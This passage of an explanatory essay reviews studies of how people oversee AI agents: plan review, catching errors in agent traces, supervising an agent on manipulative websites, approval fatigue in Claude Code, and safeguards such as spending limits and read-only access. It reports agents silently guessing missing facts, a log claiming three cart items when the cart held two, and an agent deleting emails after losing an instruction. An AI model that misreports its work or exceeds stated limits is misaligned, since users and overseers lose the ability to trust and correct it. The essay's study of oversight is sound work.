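It did not help people judge when to trust the result. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. For the aquarium, a sensible plan would be to look up the daily prices and multiply by four, then look up the price of the passes and subtract. A user could read this plan carefully, find nothing wrong, and still get a wrong answer if the agent can't find a price and guesses. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which even experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

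A lay user can still check the plan for omissions. She might notice that it leaves out her second job, or that it has the agent submit the form before she can read it.

### Finding the error in a long trace

Once the agent starts, its trace shows what it has done. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people find errors in traces from Magentic-UI, a system for supervising an agent that works in a web browser. These traces list each action, with summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

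In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium question ended with a wrong answer. The most common fault, in six attempts, was that the agent estimated the older child's ticket price after failing to find it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website.

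The answer itself doesn't reveal such a guess. Suppose two adults pay $35 each, the five-year-old pays $25 and the two-year-old gets in free. Four visits cost $380, so passes for $250 save $130. If the agent guesses that the five-year-old pays $15, it will report a saving of $90. The arithmetic in its answer will be correct, so the user can find the error only by checking the ticket page. Anyone can read that page, but the user has to know which of the agent's many steps to check.

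In the second study, participants reviewed finished tasks with one of three summaries beside the full trace. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and the second was a short text with links to screenshots. The third listed the requirements for a correct answer, whether the agent had met each one, and what it had assumed.

| Summary | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time |
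|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart shows little except the process, which may be why people did worst with it. The list of requirements gave people something to compare the answer with. But the difference between 39% and 65% is only 9 versus 15 correct judgments out of 23, and each summary came with different tasks, so one set may have been easier.

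The assumptions were popular with participants, and the agent's behavior suggests why they matter. When a children's museum in Seattle listed all its prices on one page, the agent assumed that the family lived in Washington. At the aquarium, where visitors have to tick a box to claim residency, it assumed that they didn't. Its assumption depended on the layout of the page, not on the family. Users can ask any agent to list its assumptions, and they will often recognize at once a wrong assumption about their own lives, but they will have more trouble judging one about inflation.

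The third study compared the ordinary trace with a new display that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half of them wrong. They judged 72.9% correctly with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the new display. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the whole difference came from two right answers that people rejected when using the ordinary trace.

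When people caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary trace, although with so few participants even this difference could be chance. When they missed one, they were more confident in their mistake with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, than with the ordinary trace, at 3.6. One possible reason is that the new display put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, without verifying the claim. The researchers had written the summaries by hand and deliberately followed the agent's account, even where it was false.

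These participants worked in technology, had used agents before and knew that their job was to look for errors. Many redid part of the task in the browser, which several said they wouldn't do in everyday life. People without that background, checking an agent's work at the end of a workday, might well catch fewer errors. The studies are also too small to give a reliable estimate of how often anyone catches errors. Their most useful finding is that participants tended to check the parts where they could be certain, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

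### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Some websites use dark patterns, which are designs that mislead users. A shop may pre-tick a box that shares a customer's data, or hide that registration is optional. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 imitation websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people did the tasks on eight of the sites themselves. For the other eight, they watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator and could let it continue or reject what it was doing.

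People avoided ten of the designs more often when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone. Everyone avoided four designs either way, and people avoided two less often when supervising. The improvement was largest for the pre-ticked box, which 80% avoided when supervising and 33% when working alone. Each rate comes from only about 11 people.

Supervisors did better mostly because they were cautious. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided manipulation they hadn't noticed. Outside an experiment, ending the task would also have left them without what they wanted to buy.

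In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulative designs and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Supervisors did worst on those same five, with between 25% and 82% avoiding the manipulation. Asking the user to make a difficult decision doesn't solve the problem if the page misleads the user too.

Supervisors also saw less of the page. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone, because they concentrated on whatever the agent had selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Similarly, a saver who watches an agent choose a fund can examine that fund but may never find out about a cheaper one the agent passed over.

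### Why people approve requests without reading them

Participants in that study almost always looked at what the agent was doing when it asked for explicit confirmation, such as before placing an order. Approval requests work best when they are rare and concern an action the user can understand. For example, a parent who sees aquarium tickets for the wrong Saturday can refuse before the agent pays.

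Coding agents often ask for permission far more frequently. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests.

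An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked most of the same commands. In October, it announced that the check would become the default in most Claude apps.

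Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans come up less often, and a user can compare them with what she wanted. A single command may mean nothing to her unless she remembers the plan, knows how far the agent has got and can predict what the command will do. Mitchell and colleagues argue that today's interfaces don't support this much mental work. When most decisions are routine, people answer out of habit and find it hard to switch to careful thought for an unusual one.

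The paper proposes several remedies. Users could decide in advance which actions need permission, and agents could present related actions together so that a person can judge them as a whole. For consequential steps, an agent could offer alternatives instead of a single action to accept or reject. Software could check whatever doesn't require judgment. An organisation could also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether its reviewers are still paying attention. The paper doesn't test these measures, but most of them would at least reduce the number of approval requests.

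They also warn that, over the longer term, careless approvals may teach agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, if developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and use them in training.

### Who steps in, and when

A user can let the agent work and interrupt it when something goes wrong, instead of approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code's users do this more as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.

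Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. The figures are consistent with that, but they don't show how many errors users missed. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). Non-experts often can't do this, so they may have to rely on the agent to stop by itself. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, though it may not have paused at the right moments.

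Knowledge of the subject also seems to help people direct an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, but only 20% of those on how to do it. An AI rated each user's expertise in the task, so an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew exactly which accounting rules a program had to follow.

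Sessions ended in success, with firm evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time for novices and 28% to 33% of the time for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else. The ratings may exaggerate the effect of expertise. They depended partly on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so some users may have looked more expert because their sessions went well. Still, most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so lay users might benefit from learning the basics of a subject before delegating work in it.

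### Limits that need no subject knowledge

Some controls, like the separate account for a trading agent, work even if the user never spots an error. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, however capable it is. Users can make the same choice on a smaller scale, for example by not allowing an agent to submit a tax return even though it is able to.

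| Control | What it can prevent | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | A payment larger than the user can afford to lose | A small payment for the wrong thing |
| Read-only access | Changes to her records, or their deletion | A wrong conclusion drawn from the records |
| Draft before submission | A filing or message that she hasn't seen | A legal error that she can't recognise in the draft |
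| Reversible actions, such as edits to a copy | Permanent loss, if she notices in time | An error that nobody notices until it is too late |

A spending limit can greatly reduce losses from an agent's mistakes, even if the agent makes just as many and the user catches none of them. Suppose an agent that buys supplies for a small business has a 2% chance of making a $10,000 mistake and a 10% chance of making a $200 one. The average loss is $220, with $200 from the large mistake and $20 from the small one. If the agent can't spend more than $500, the large mistake costs at most $500 and the average loss falls to at most $30.

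The limit has to be built into the software or the account. An instruction in a prompt is weaker. The Meta researcher told her agent not to delete emails without permission, but the agent lost that instruction. Likewise, read-only access protects a folder of tax documents only if the agent has no way to change the files.

A draft is useful only if the user looks at the draft itself. In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant asked the agent to add a pizza to an online cart, then garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Users should open the cart, form or message before approving anything, rather than rely on the agent's description.

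Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public service were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But about half of that activity was software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. In a lawsuit, the only irreversible action may be the filing that the rest of the work was meant to produce.

If a litigant gave her agent read-only access to her documents, a spending limit of zero and no way to contact the court, it couldn't delete her evidence or file anything without her. But it could still write a brief that leaves out her best argument, and she might not notice even after reading the draft several times. Because the agent can't file the brief itself, she can first show it to someone who would notice the omission, as long as she does so before the deadline.
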